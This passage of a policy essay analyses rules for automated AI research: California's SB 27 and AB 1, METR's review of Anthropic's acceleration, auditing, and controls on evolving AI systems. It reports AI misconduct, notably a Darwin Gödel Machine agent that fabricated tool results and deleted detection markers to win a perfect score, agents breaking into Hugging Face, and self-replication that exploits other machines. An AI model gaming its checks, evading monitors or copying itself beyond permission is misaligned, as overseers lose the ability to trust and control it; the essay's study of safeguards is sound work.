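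Lifland and colleagues think SB 27 might "quite optimistically" gain a year or so if the exemption were removed, but they worry that it could come too late. One of them gives a median estimate of May 2027, a month after the cap would start, for an AI system better than any human AI researcher. The others' median dates are later in 2027.

### The employees' letter and conditional pacing

Pacing, or deliberately limiting how fast capabilities advance, attracted wide attention in July 2026, when more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter to the US government. They asked it to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories requested the ability to slow down but did not endorse a particular cap. They also sought an international effort, whereas SB 27 would act through a single state.

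IFP examined the letter's claims that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be seriously risky, and that building the option to pace is a good response. It found some evidence for the first claim. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028, and a simple METR forecast puts AI's share of AI research tasks above 99% by 2032. On one open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97% within days, compared with 23% for two human researchers in a similar time.

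It is less clear that automation has made AI progress faster. Anthropic's own benchmarks show a speedup, but IFP points out that independent tests by Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. IFP considers the letter's other two claims plausible but hard to measure, and thinks they justify preparing now.

IFP proposes a conditional form of pacing. The government would identify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to cause severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company could automate as much as it liked until it crossed a threshold, when it would get incentives to move staff and compute from that activity to other work, such as serving customers, developing applications, making AI safer or helping society withstand its effects. IFP says that AI might still improve much faster than it does today under this arrangement.

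SB 27 meets some of IFP's criteria for near-term policies. It encourages companies to spread existing AI to more customers, and its monthly reports would be useful even if automated research turned out to be harmless. But IFP also wants measures to target only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and SB 27 would cap all frontier research, including work on a better translation model.

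IFP does not specify thresholds, and the 25 researchers Field interviewed could not agree on red lines. A conditional rule may therefore spare companies needless limits, but it gives everyone a reason to keep arguing about whether the condition has been met. A cap that starts on a fixed date avoids that argument, at the risk of slowing research that was never dangerous. SB 27 would fall somewhere in between, because its quarterly reviews would let the state adjust the cap as evidence came in without committing to a trigger in advance.

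Conditional pacing would still require monitoring compute. Lifland points out that the government needs a way to stop a company that fails a safety condition, and that the company could continue on unmonitored chips. Almost any form of pacing short of switching off the chips would therefore need verified accounts of compute. These will take time to set up, so it makes sense to start with them even if the cap itself is still disputed.

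### Support, doubts and federal preemption

Supporters argue that competition prevents companies from slowing down on their own. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke at the bill's launch, said that companies largely neglect basic safety practices because they fear falling behind (White, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). A cap that binds all the leading companies would reduce that pressure, since no company would have to slow down alone. Mowshowitz also lists two OpenAI researchers who welcomed SB 27 and a Google DeepMind researcher who hopes Google will support it.

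Mowshowitz endorses the bill, but says he would not have a year ago because he would have feared that the state would carry it out badly or too aggressively. He now thinks self-improvement may be so close that the risk is worth taking. This argument depends heavily on short timelines. If full automation is ten years away, the state could spend a few years testing the reports before it limits anything.

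An obvious objection is that American companies would slow down while Chinese ones caught up. In their August proposal, Lifland and colleagues reply that a domestic slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil from and fewer advances to steal. This is reasonable as long as Chinese companies depend on American work, but they could still overtake American companies if the slowdown lasted long enough.

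The pseudonymous commentator Roon thinks AB 1 seems good and supports other parts of SB 27, but has doubts about fractional compute caps. These doubts are reasonable because capping research at a percentage of compute would favor established companies with many users. A company with a popular chatbot can easily use 80% of its compute for customers, while a research laboratory with few customers might have to leave chips idle or give its services away to bring its research share down. A fixed limit on the amount of research compute would avoid this, though regulators would have to choose a new number whenever chips or algorithms improved.

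Congress could also make the bill unenforceable by passing the draft Great American AI Act, which would override state laws on model development for three years. A cap on research compute is a clear example of such a law. According to Newsweek, federal lawmakers are considering how to address AI in the Congress that begins on 3 January 2027. If that Congress passed the draft unchanged in the spring, California could not enforce the cap until 2030. AI would have taken over the research well before then if the forecasts behind SB 27 are right.

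## Reporting, audits and inspectors inside companies

A cap on research compute, like almost every other control on automated research, depends on figures that only the companies hold. Governments usually learn about a model when its developer releases it, but the developer may first use it for months to help build its successor, or may never release it.

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 describes one such model, Model 2. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. On Anthropic's general capabilities index, it was only about a month ahead. Mowshowitz guesses that the company left out many general skills because it wanted the model for internal work. A regulator would have missed Model 2 by watching product launches and underestimated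 it by relying on general benchmarks.

### What the laws require before release

A company deploys a model internally when it provides the model only to its own staff. Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* why this can be riskier than serving customers. Companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request. An internal model may also have permission to change experimental code, start training runs and direct other AI systems, which no customer's chatbot can do.

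Kwon and Casper compared how the main laws treated internal deployment in January 2026.

| Law | Does it cover internal use? | Regular reports | Serious incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes, but it does not define key terms such as "extensively" | Quarterly summaries of risks from internal use; yearly review of the safety framework | Report within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes, with the same undefined terms; developers must also register | Same as California | Report within 72 hours |
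| EU AI Act and code of practice | Probably, when a company puts a system into service for its own use | Detailed model reports only when a model goes on the market; a general safety framework before that | Report throughout the model's life |

Kwon and Casper found gaps in the laws. Their scope is unclear, because a company that gives a new model to 50 researchers could argue that it isn't using the model "extensively". The European law also exempts systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper consider this exemption narrow, but a developer might still try to claim it for an agent that only does AI research.

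The laws are also written as if a model stays much the same between reports. Neither American law defines which changes require an updated disclosure before the next quarterly summary. AIDE² accepted seven rewrites of its research agent in eight days. At that pace, an agent would change about 80 times in a quarter. The European code requires a new assessment after a material change, but the developer decides which changes are material.

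The third gap is that regulators cannot find out for themselves which internal models exist. California and New York receive confidential summaries without the underlying test data, and neither state's law provides for independent verification. A federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let regulators request code, data and model weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask, and they could enforce the bill's rules only after an external release. By contrast, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has inspectors at nuclear plants, and drug companies must submit their trial plans before testing begins.

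Employees can fill part of this gap if the law protects them. SB 53 protects certain employees who report problems, while Kwon and Casper found no such protection in the RAISE Act. IFP recommends that Congress legislate whistleblower protection for automated AI research, along with transparency and incident reporting. This would cost little and require no new monitoring technology. But an employee who thinks a quarterly summary has left out a model would still have to work out whether the company was using it "extensively".

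### Indicators of automated research

Better reporting laws would have to specify what to report. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes indicators of how far companies have automated their research and whether people can still oversee it. It argues that existing data come mainly from capability benchmarks, which may not reflect what happens inside a company. The table lists the main indicators, with a simple way to compute each.

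| Indicator | A way to compute it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on research tasks | Share of test tasks that an AI system completes | Models reach the top of the scale, or do well only on tasks with clear answers |
| Compute efficiency | Compute the old method needs for a result, divided by what the new one needs | People may have found the improvement without AI |
| Capital share | Spending on compute and other capital, divided by all research spending | Rises when chips become more expensive |
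| Researchers' time | Share of hours spent on coding, planning experiments or checking AI's work | Staff may log their hours carelessly |
| Staff views | Average estimate of how much AI speeds up work | People judge their own productivity badly |
| Subversion incidents | Number of times AI systems undermined the research process or its oversight | Better detection raises the count |
| Oversight tests | Share of deliberate sabotage attempts that the company's monitoring catches | Real sabotage may be subtler |
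| Reviews of past defects | Defects for a given amount of work, and the time taken to find them, by severity | Leaves out defects that nobody has found |

A single figure, such as the capital share, is rarely enough. Suppose a company spends $2 billion a year on research staff and $8 billion on compute, for a capital share of 80%. If chip prices rise by a quarter, the same compute costs $10 billion and the share rises to 83%, although AI does no more of the research. The share also combines compute for experiments with compute for running AI researchers. In their September paper, Chan and colleagues ask companies to report spending on staff, experiments and AI labour separately, which would let economists estimate the returns to research effort more reliably.

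Benchmarks have a short useful life. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce published research from the original code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, models went from scoring about 20% in 2024 to saturating the test fifteen months later. Further improvements in research ability would then barely change the score.

Staff surveys are easy to run, but companies have used them badly. METR (2026) reviewed the survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and criticised its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because other evidence supported that conclusion. Redwood Research suggests that Anthropic publish the exact question and how long people spent answering it, which would at least let readers discount a careless survey.

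Oversight tests seem the most immediately useful, because they find faults that a company can repair. METR lists two such tests from 2026, at Anthropic in March and at OpenAI in October. Each lasted three weeks and found new vulnerabilities in the systems that monitor the company's internal agents.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside study of automated research so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the company's use of AI. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

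This access was unusually good. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's description, which also includes figures on pretraining and reinforcement learning, scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future model. But Anthropic could refuse individual requests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves.

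The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It included a model that Anthropic never released, using the date when most employees gained access to it. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's earlier estimate was about 1.7, and that data from public models alone could suggest a single jump at Mythos instead of a lasting change. The data from internal models make a lasting change more likely.

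That confidence interval covers only uncertainty about each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit about equally well. The ratio depends as much on the earlier period as on the recent one. If scores rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 points a year afterwards, the ratio is 1.9. If the earlier period was unusually slow and the normal pace was 13 points a year, the ratio is about 1.5, even though recent progress is the same. METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, two possible explanations are that the index understates Anthropic's earlier progress or that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other companies do.

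After considering the index alongside all the other evidence, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The team was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that AI now let them try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the largest factor. On its own, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important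 parts of training, though researchers saw "signs of life".

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The finding matters to anyone who expects the acceleration to stall, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted the details.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

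In informal Slack polls answered with emoji reactions, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, still finds the figure plausible. She works at METR but did not take part in its assessment or see the redacted evidence.

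Cotra starts from the fact that models improve through both better software and more training compute. Suppose each contributes one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. If compute keeps growing at the same rate, software must contribute three units, triple its current rate, to double the total to four. Under other reasonable assumptions, software progress has to become 2.5 times faster. Cotra widens the range to between two and three times because both METR's estimate and AI's share of the acceleration are uncertain.

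Software progress also depends on labour and on compute for experiments. Cotra assumes the two are equally important and progress grows with the square root of each. Making progress two to three times faster therefore requires labour to speed up by a factor of four to nine. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so she raises her estimate of the required labour speedup to about ten.

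The square-root formula assumes that researchers can replace compute moderately well, with an elasticity of substitution of 1. One of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates is below 1 and the other is above it. If the lower one is right, no amount of extra labour could produce the threefold increase in Cotra's example. The agreement between her ten and the staff's twelve is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Both figures could be wrong, and Anthropic withheld data that would help to test them.

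### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to state when the redactions affected its findings. METR writes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists the missing material, which includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment more than METR would like.

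Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder in charge of its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. The company had given a similar reason earlier in the year when, according to Forecasting AI Futures, it attributed the identifiable gains behind Mythos to human research but shared the supporting details only with outside reviewers.

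Companies have a serious reason to keep training methods secret, since a published method could speed up every competitor. That reason is weaker for an estimate of how quickly algorithms are improving, which would help a rival much less than the algorithms themselves and is the figure policymakers most need.

The assessment had other weaknesses. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. California would need the same information to enforce SB 27. One member of the METR team had also discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this conflict of interest, and a colleague without one reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

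Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". According to Cotra, the company reaches it when capabilities advance twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version of this disclosure, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR used figures from that version to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 on one leading indicator, and suggested "roughly two" as a more informative description.

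Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. In the filing for its share sale, the company said only that it "may imminently meet" it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had crossed an early warning threshold. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 includes values both below and above two, so the public evidence can't show whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Anthropic makes that judgment itself and has a commercial interest in the answer.

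### The voluntary reports of September 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on their automated research in September 2026. Anthropic reported what share of its work AI leads, how well people can oversee and interrupt research agents, and what resources the agents use. According to Bodkin and colleagues, OpenAI reported productivity, the speed of experiments, and how much its researchers use coding agents for different kinds of work. It also reported the agents' success rates and how often people had to step in, by task length.

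OpenAI's success rates by task length are more useful for seeing where agents still fail, while Anthropic's single figure, the share of work that AI leads, makes a trend easier to follow. Neither measure can be converted into the other, so readers can't compare the companies. Chan and colleagues call such reporting uneven and recommend a standard set of indicators. Because the reporting is voluntary, a company can also stop publishing a figure as soon as it becomes embarrassing.

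The rate at which people intervene is especially easy to misread. If it falls from 20% of tasks to 5%, the agents may have become more reliable, or staff may have stopped checking. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the rate also doesn't show whether a researcher understood the code or saw a bad result and told the agent to try again. To tell these cases apart, someone has to look at the work and talk to the people who approved it.

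### AB 1's embedded evaluators

AB 1 would make this kind of outside scrutiny compulsory for the largest developers. Mowshowitz summarises the bill as SB 53 with "actual enforcement" and embedded evaluators, who are independent inspectors working inside AI companies. It also covers critical safety incidents, compliance, emergency shutdown and penalties, and would create a California Frontier AI Preparedness Center. The bill is at an early stage and may change. Mowshowitz strongly endorses it but expects some technical problems to be fixed first.

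METR's experience suggests that an inspector would need access to documents and staff to learn how a company measures its progress, and should also be able to test internal models. Existing standards for auditors differ a lot on access. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators described by Bodkin and colleagues, covers access to AI systems, data and documents but not to the development process, source code or staff. A stricter scale by Brundage and colleagues has four levels of assurance. From the second level up, auditors stay for months, examine a company's safety and security processes, and interview its staff. An inspector looking for an evolutionary search would need at least the second level, because the scoring program and the records of what happened to the winning code are internal.

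Inspectors are easier to keep independent if the law has the state assign them than if companies invite them, because state-assigned inspectors do not risk losing access by writing a critical report. They could still hope for a job at the company, which can pay far more than a state agency. Banning inspectors from going straight to work for a company they have inspected would reduce this problem, but would also deter some of the few people qualified for the work.

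An inspector also needs the power to finish a check that the company would prefer to drop, as Anthropic dropped the one on its compute. The power to demand records matters most, since an inspector who can only ask for them will get only the ones the company thinks are harmless. The state needs fines for ordinary failures, because few governors would shut down a major company over a late report. An emergency shutdown makes more sense when an inspector finds a research loop that the staff can no longer control.

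Anthropic and OpenAI have already committed to embedding outside auditors, according to Bodkin and colleagues. This makes AB 1 a smaller step than it would have been a year ago. The law's main addition would be to prevent a company from withdrawing after a bad report.

### Testing whether staff understand the research

Embedded auditors could also run the comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues proposed in October 2026, in which staff explain AI-made research without AI's help. Bodkin and colleagues give some evidence that this understanding is at risk. They cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood the concepts less well, and were worse at reading and debugging code, than those who didn't. The AI users were not significantly faster on average. Bodkin and colleagues also analysed leading open-source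 AI projects and found more code and fewer review comments per line. Comment counts are a crude measure of attention, but the change is in the expected direction.

The auditors first study a contribution's code, experiments and history without telling the team. If they proceed, they schedule a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, soon enough that nobody has time to learn the material from scratch. The team may use AI to find and display its work, but not to analyse it or produce answers. For every important aspect, at least one person must answer adequately and show that someone understood it when the team approved the work.

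The team can pass, pass with conditions or fail. If the meeting doesn't take place in time, the contribution goes on hold as if the team had failed. When an expert leaves, colleagues who keep building on an important system have about two months to regain the lost understanding. Teams can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal. Managers may not punish anyone for a poor result. This rule is sensible because staff who fear for their jobs will rehearse answers instead of admitting that they don't know.

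The number of audits needed depends on how common failures are, just as it does when a verifier re-runs a sample of declared jobs. If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the chance drops to 58%, and reaching 99% would take 90 audits. Random audits are good at detecting a general loss of understanding but can easily miss one dangerous project, so Bodkin and colleagues would also let auditors choose contributions that look risky. Seventeen audit meetings take about 26 hours, but preparation is the main burden because the auditors need to be as expert as the researchers.

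Nobody designs the code that wins an evolutionary search, so it can be hard to explain. Google's engineers could explain AlphaEvolve's one-line scheduling rule in a few minutes, but a research agent that has rewritten itself many times would be much harder. Staff would have to study what the agent's code does and how it fails before they approved it. The search could still test thousands of candidates overnight, because staff wouldn't have to explain the rejected ones. The audit would slow down only the adoption of results that people don't understand, so it suits this research better than a cap on the whole search.

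### The public, regulators and auditors

A public report lets researchers test its claims, investors and customers compare companies, and voters decide whether to support a law such as AB 1. University groups would gain data they could never produce themselves. But competitors can read it too, so a company will publish totals and leave out the methods. A public figure for AI's share of research, for example, can show that something is changing but not why.

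Regulators can receive more detail under a duty of confidentiality and combine reports from several companies. If three developers independently report the same kind of sabotage by their research agents, a regulator can warn the others, which no single company could do. Regulators can also order changes and impose fines. But they need experts who can interpret the data, and under SB 53 they get only summaries. Confidential reports also do little to help voters judge whether the regulator is doing its job.

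Auditors can see the original evidence and question the people who produced it. Only this arrangement has let anyone outside Anthropic examine most of the important data. But METR could not order the company to do anything or show the public why it reached its conclusions. Its right to disclose that redactions had affected its findings was valuable because readers knew what kind of evidence was missing. Every law that lets a company redact an auditor's report should give the auditor the same right.

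These channels work better together. An auditor could check the raw data, send the full findings to a regulator and publish a version without the methods. Congress could also subpoena the full METR report, as the journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested and Mowshowitz recommends. Someone with the power to act would then have the evidence as well as the conclusion. For example, if California wanted to tighten a limit on research under SB 27, the company could challenge the state's findings in court. A judge would need more than an auditor's word that the redacted figures supported those findings.

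## Controlling how evolving systems copy, vary and are selected

Evolution requires copies, inherited differences between the copies, and something that lets some versions leave more copies than others. One set of proposals would give inspectors inside companies rules to enforce for each of these requirements. The rules could limit who may make a copy, specify what records must accompany a changed version, and restrict which traits a developer may reward.

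The evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published these proposals in April 2026 in PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. Their paper's abstract, quoted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, defines "evolvable AI" as systems whose "components, learning rules, and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution". The biologist Rainey (2023) had already warned that self-replicating AI could spread rapidly beyond human control, and the PNAS paper explains how ordinary AI development might lead to that.

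### Breeders and ecosystems

In what the paper calls a breeder scenario, people decide what counts as success and which variants reproduce, as farmers do with livestock. AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine both work this way. In an ecosystem scenario, nobody sets the goal, and variants become common by spreading, seizing resources or evading removal.

The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes one of the paper's examples, a digital ecosystem called Tierra that Tom Ray designed more than 30 years ago. Self-copying programs competed for memory and processor time without a scoring program to direct them. Parasites evolved that skipped the resource-intensive copying steps and took what they needed from nearby hosts. The hosts evolved resistance, and a second layer of parasites followed.

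Tierra's programs were far simpler than a language model, which helps explain why Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect danger before AI reaches human-level intelligence. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals although it has no intelligence. Harm doesn't require intent either, because AI systems and people depend on some of the same resources, and a system that copies itself efficiently would eventually take some that people need.

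AI could also evolve faster than organisms do. A variant can pass on what it has learned, and it can copy a working module from public code instead of relying on random mutation.

According to the paper, breeding is safer than an ecosystem, but breeders may lose control too. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which might help a system escape, unlike the milk or larger fruit that farmers selected for. The paper acknowledges that, for now, people maintain these systems, self-improvement mostly happens in sandboxes, and no known agent can fully replicate itself.

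### Permission before copying

The first proposal would require human approval before an AI system deploys or hosts itself. According to the institute's release, central control over reproduction needs to be "absolute and complete", because any weaker control favours the variants that evade it, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

Scanning for copies and deleting them can quickly select for variants that evade the scanner. Suppose a scanner deletes 99% of ordinary copies in each round but only 50% of a rare evasive variant, and all survivors then multiply equally. The ratio of evasive to ordinary copies grows 50-fold each round. If the variant starts at one in a million, it outnumbers ordinary copies about six to one after four rounds.

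Control doesn't have to be perfect, but it does have to remove every variant faster than that variant can reproduce. If each survivor makes only one copy per round, the evasive variant's numbers stay steady, and a scanner that caught 60% of it would drive it extinct. Approving copies one by one may still not be enough. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) shows that agents can each pass their own safety check and still break a collective limit together.

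A permit system also has to specify which AI systems need a permit. In a letter to PNAS, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) propose checking for five properties that together make up an evolutionary loop. The table applies their test to two real systems and a hypothetical commercial agent.

| Property | Darwin Gödel Machine | Tierra | Agent with its own cloud account |
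|---|---|---|---|
| Makes new copies by itself | A fixed program decides when | Yes | Yes, if it can start new machines |
| Passes on changes | Code | Code | Instructions, memories and tools |
| Produces variation | Edits by the parent agent | Copying errors | Rewrites of its own instructions |
| Faces selection | Benchmark scores | Competition for memory and processor time | Whatever keeps customers paying for it |
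| Can act on the outside world | Barely: a sandbox with limited network access | No | Yes |

Counting how many of the five properties a system has would give misleading results. Tierra has four and has never threatened anyone, because its programs cannot leave a simulated computer. The commercial agent could be much less inventive than Tierra and still deserve more attention. A permit therefore makes most sense for systems that can both start their own copies and reach outside machines.

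The permit would also have to cover a whole run, because spending five minutes reviewing each of 10,000 candidates in an evolutionary search would take more than 800 hours. A developer's review board could approve the run once, with a maximum number of copies, a list of permitted machines, an end date and a named person who can stop it. For copies outside the developer's own systems, a regulator could issue the permit, and cloud providers could enforce it by refusing to start a machine for an agent without one. Rana and Singh would go further and forbid agents to acquire cloud resources autonomously or deploy themselves unsupervised.

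The developer would log each copy's parent, location, permit, and start and stop times. An auditor could then compare the log with the cloud provider's bills. If the permit allows 200 copies and the bills show 260, the developer would have to explain the extra 60. Testers could also put an agent in a decoy network with unused machines and see whether it copies itself without permission. Researchers already run related experiments on a platform called RepliBench.

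Permits work well against careless developers but poorly against an agent that has already escaped. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't have permission to use the internet. If an agent steals a stranger's cloud account, the usage won't appear on its developer's bills, so the network itself has to block what the permit forbids.

### A register of variants

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also propose treating model variants like genetic material by recording where they came from and reviewing them before use. The proposal covers adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that change a model's behaviour, and merges, which combine the parameters of two or more models.

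Rana and Singh would also require lineage records for instructions, memories, tools, reward models and deployment settings. They cite Continual Harness, a 2026 system in which an agent revises its own instructions, skills and memory during one continuous run. A register that listed only model weights could miss most of those changes.

Each entry in the register could contain a fingerprint of the variant, the fingerprints of its parents, the change, the test results and the places where the variant runs. The fingerprint is a short number calculated from the whole file. If somebody finds a flaw in one variant, the developer can use the register to find that variant's descendants. With three offspring per variant, five generations would contain 363 descendants, too many to trace from memory.

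The developer would keep the register, and a regulator would set its format and have the right to inspect it. Websites that host models could require uploaders to name the parents of a new variant. Rana and Singh also want variants to be signed and revocable. A developer would sign each approved fingerprint with a secret key. Before running an agent, a computer would check the signature and a list of withdrawn variants. To recall a faulty agent, the developer would add it to the list.

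An auditor could check the register by choosing entries at random, applying the recorded change to the recorded parent and comparing the result's fingerprint with the one in the register. This works well for code, because the same edit always produces the same file, but less well for trained models, because two runs of the same training recipe can give slightly different parameters. Altering a single parameter also changes the fingerprint completely, so somebody could easily hide a model's origin. The auditor would then have to compare the two models' parameters directly to judge whether they are related.

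The Darwin Gödel Machine shows that such a record is practical for a small research group. Zhang and colleagues could use their record of code changes and test results to trace an agent's ancestry and return to an earlier version. They also promised to publish the full logs. For university research, this is close to normal good practice and helps others reproduce the work. It would be harder for a company whose agents store memories of customers' private documents, because the record would include those memories.

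### What the scoring program rewards

The third proposal is to change selection pressures so that deception gives no advantage. Selection can produce deception in very simple systems. *After 150 years of watching*, a review of animal and robot behaviour, describes experiments by Floreano and colleagues in which robots evolved ways of signalling to one another, including deceptive ones. In an evolutionary search, the obvious way to apply this proposal is to change the scoring program.

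The Darwin Gödel Machine team unintentionally tested what happens when a scoring program has a flaw. Their agent's language model sometimes wrote that it had run tests and that they had all passed, when it had not run anything. The researchers used the evolutionary loop to look for a fix. They had the agent's code insert markers into the log whenever it really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating tool use. An agent could score up to 2 points, with more points for fewer fabrications and for real tool use.

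In 150 rounds, the search produced two promising agents. One scored 1.67 legitimately, and came from a lineage that had learned to recognise invented tool results and remove them from the text. The other scored a perfect 2.0 after two modifications. It had deleted the code that inserted the markers the detector relied on, despite instructions to leave the markers alone, so the model could still invent tool results without being detected.

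The team had hidden the checking functions from the agents, and found that this kind of cheating was more common when the functions were visible. But the agents could edit the code that contained the markers, so they could still get around the checks. A useful rule would therefore have to protect everything the score depends on, including logs and measuring code. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring a part of the system that no agent can modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest.

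The researchers' other precautions would not have caught the cheat. Besides using sandboxes and time limits, they restricted the agents' network access, kept them from altering the host computer and never deployed them in a real development environment. These measures limit the damage an agent can do, but they don't show whether its score is genuine. The researchers could tell from the record of code changes, which showed exactly what the agent had deleted. If they had looked only at the scores, they would have chosen the cheating agent over the honest one.

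The same work also shows that a control point can easily disappear. Zhang and colleagues kept the rules for choosing parents fixed because their computing budget was limited, but they hope future versions will let the agents change them. The Hyperagents system can already edit its own procedure for making modifications, and so can Gödel Agent, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). A rule that relies on a fixed scoring program should explicitly require that the program stay fixed.

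The research team would still write the scoring program, since nobody else knows the problem well enough. The team would record each version of the program, everything it reads, and any change made during a run. Someone outside the team would keep a second set of tests that the search never uses. A winning candidate that does very well on the team's tests but badly on the second set has probably learned to game the score. For the cheating agent, a counter outside the sandbox that recorded actual tool calls would have been enough.

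Routine tests for deception, which the PNAS paper recommends, need the same separation. Suppose a search produces 10,000 candidates, 100 of them deceptive, and a test catches 95 of those. If deception raises the score, the remaining five may rank at the top and become the parents of the next generation. The longer the test stays inside the loop, the more the search favours deceptive variants that can pass it. Developers should use one deception test for selection and keep another for checking the result.

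### Boudry's objection

The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied in PNAS in July 2026 with *Domesticated, not feral*. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous, but said the paper "overstated" how close it is. *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* gives his argument at greater length. None of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents copies itself in the wild, and people still decide which ones reproduce because the benchmarks come from people. Boudry regards this as domestication, which he defines in an essay for Human Progress as human control over reproduction.

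His earlier paper with the philosopher Simon Friederich, *The Selfish Machine*, treats the difference as a matter of degree. According to its abstract, reproduced in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), evolution becomes less Darwinian the more that intelligent agents direct it. Companies, customers and regulators mostly want obedient AI, so even ruthless competition could favour docile systems over selfish ones. Boudry points out that decades of work have made chess computers stronger but no harder to control.

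The chess example is less reassuring for this research. Nothing a chess computer learns would help it copy itself, whereas a coding agent's job includes installing software, managing machines and finding ways around errors. Those skills would be very useful for escaping, whether or not the agent had any drive to escape.

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) defend their warning about breeding by arguing that developers can judge complex systems only by their behaviour, so rare catastrophic failures may go unnoticed. For example, a system that passes all of 3,000 random tests probably fails less than once in a thousand uses, but if it runs a million times a day, it could still fail hundreds of times daily.

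They also cite experiments in which AI systems replicated without explicit prompting or copied themselves by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. This claim is stronger than the April paper's statement that known agents could not fully replicate. Copying a program to a vulnerable machine is still far from surviving for many generations while people try to remove it. They also concede in the reply that evolution has not yet played a part.

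In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers that dog breeders also judged animals by what they could see, without understanding genetics. He doubts that language models really deceive, because deception in biology helps the deceiver survive or reproduce, and a deployed model gains no such benefit from fooling someone.

He is probably right about most chatbots, but the cheating agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine is a small-scale counterexample. It raised its score by disabling the detector, which made it more likely to become a parent. Selection could favour this trick without the agent having any desire to survive. The researchers controlled reproduction throughout, so this was domestication with a faulty test, and the remedy is a better scoring program. The case supports the authors' concern about breeding but doesn't show that an ecosystem scenario is close.

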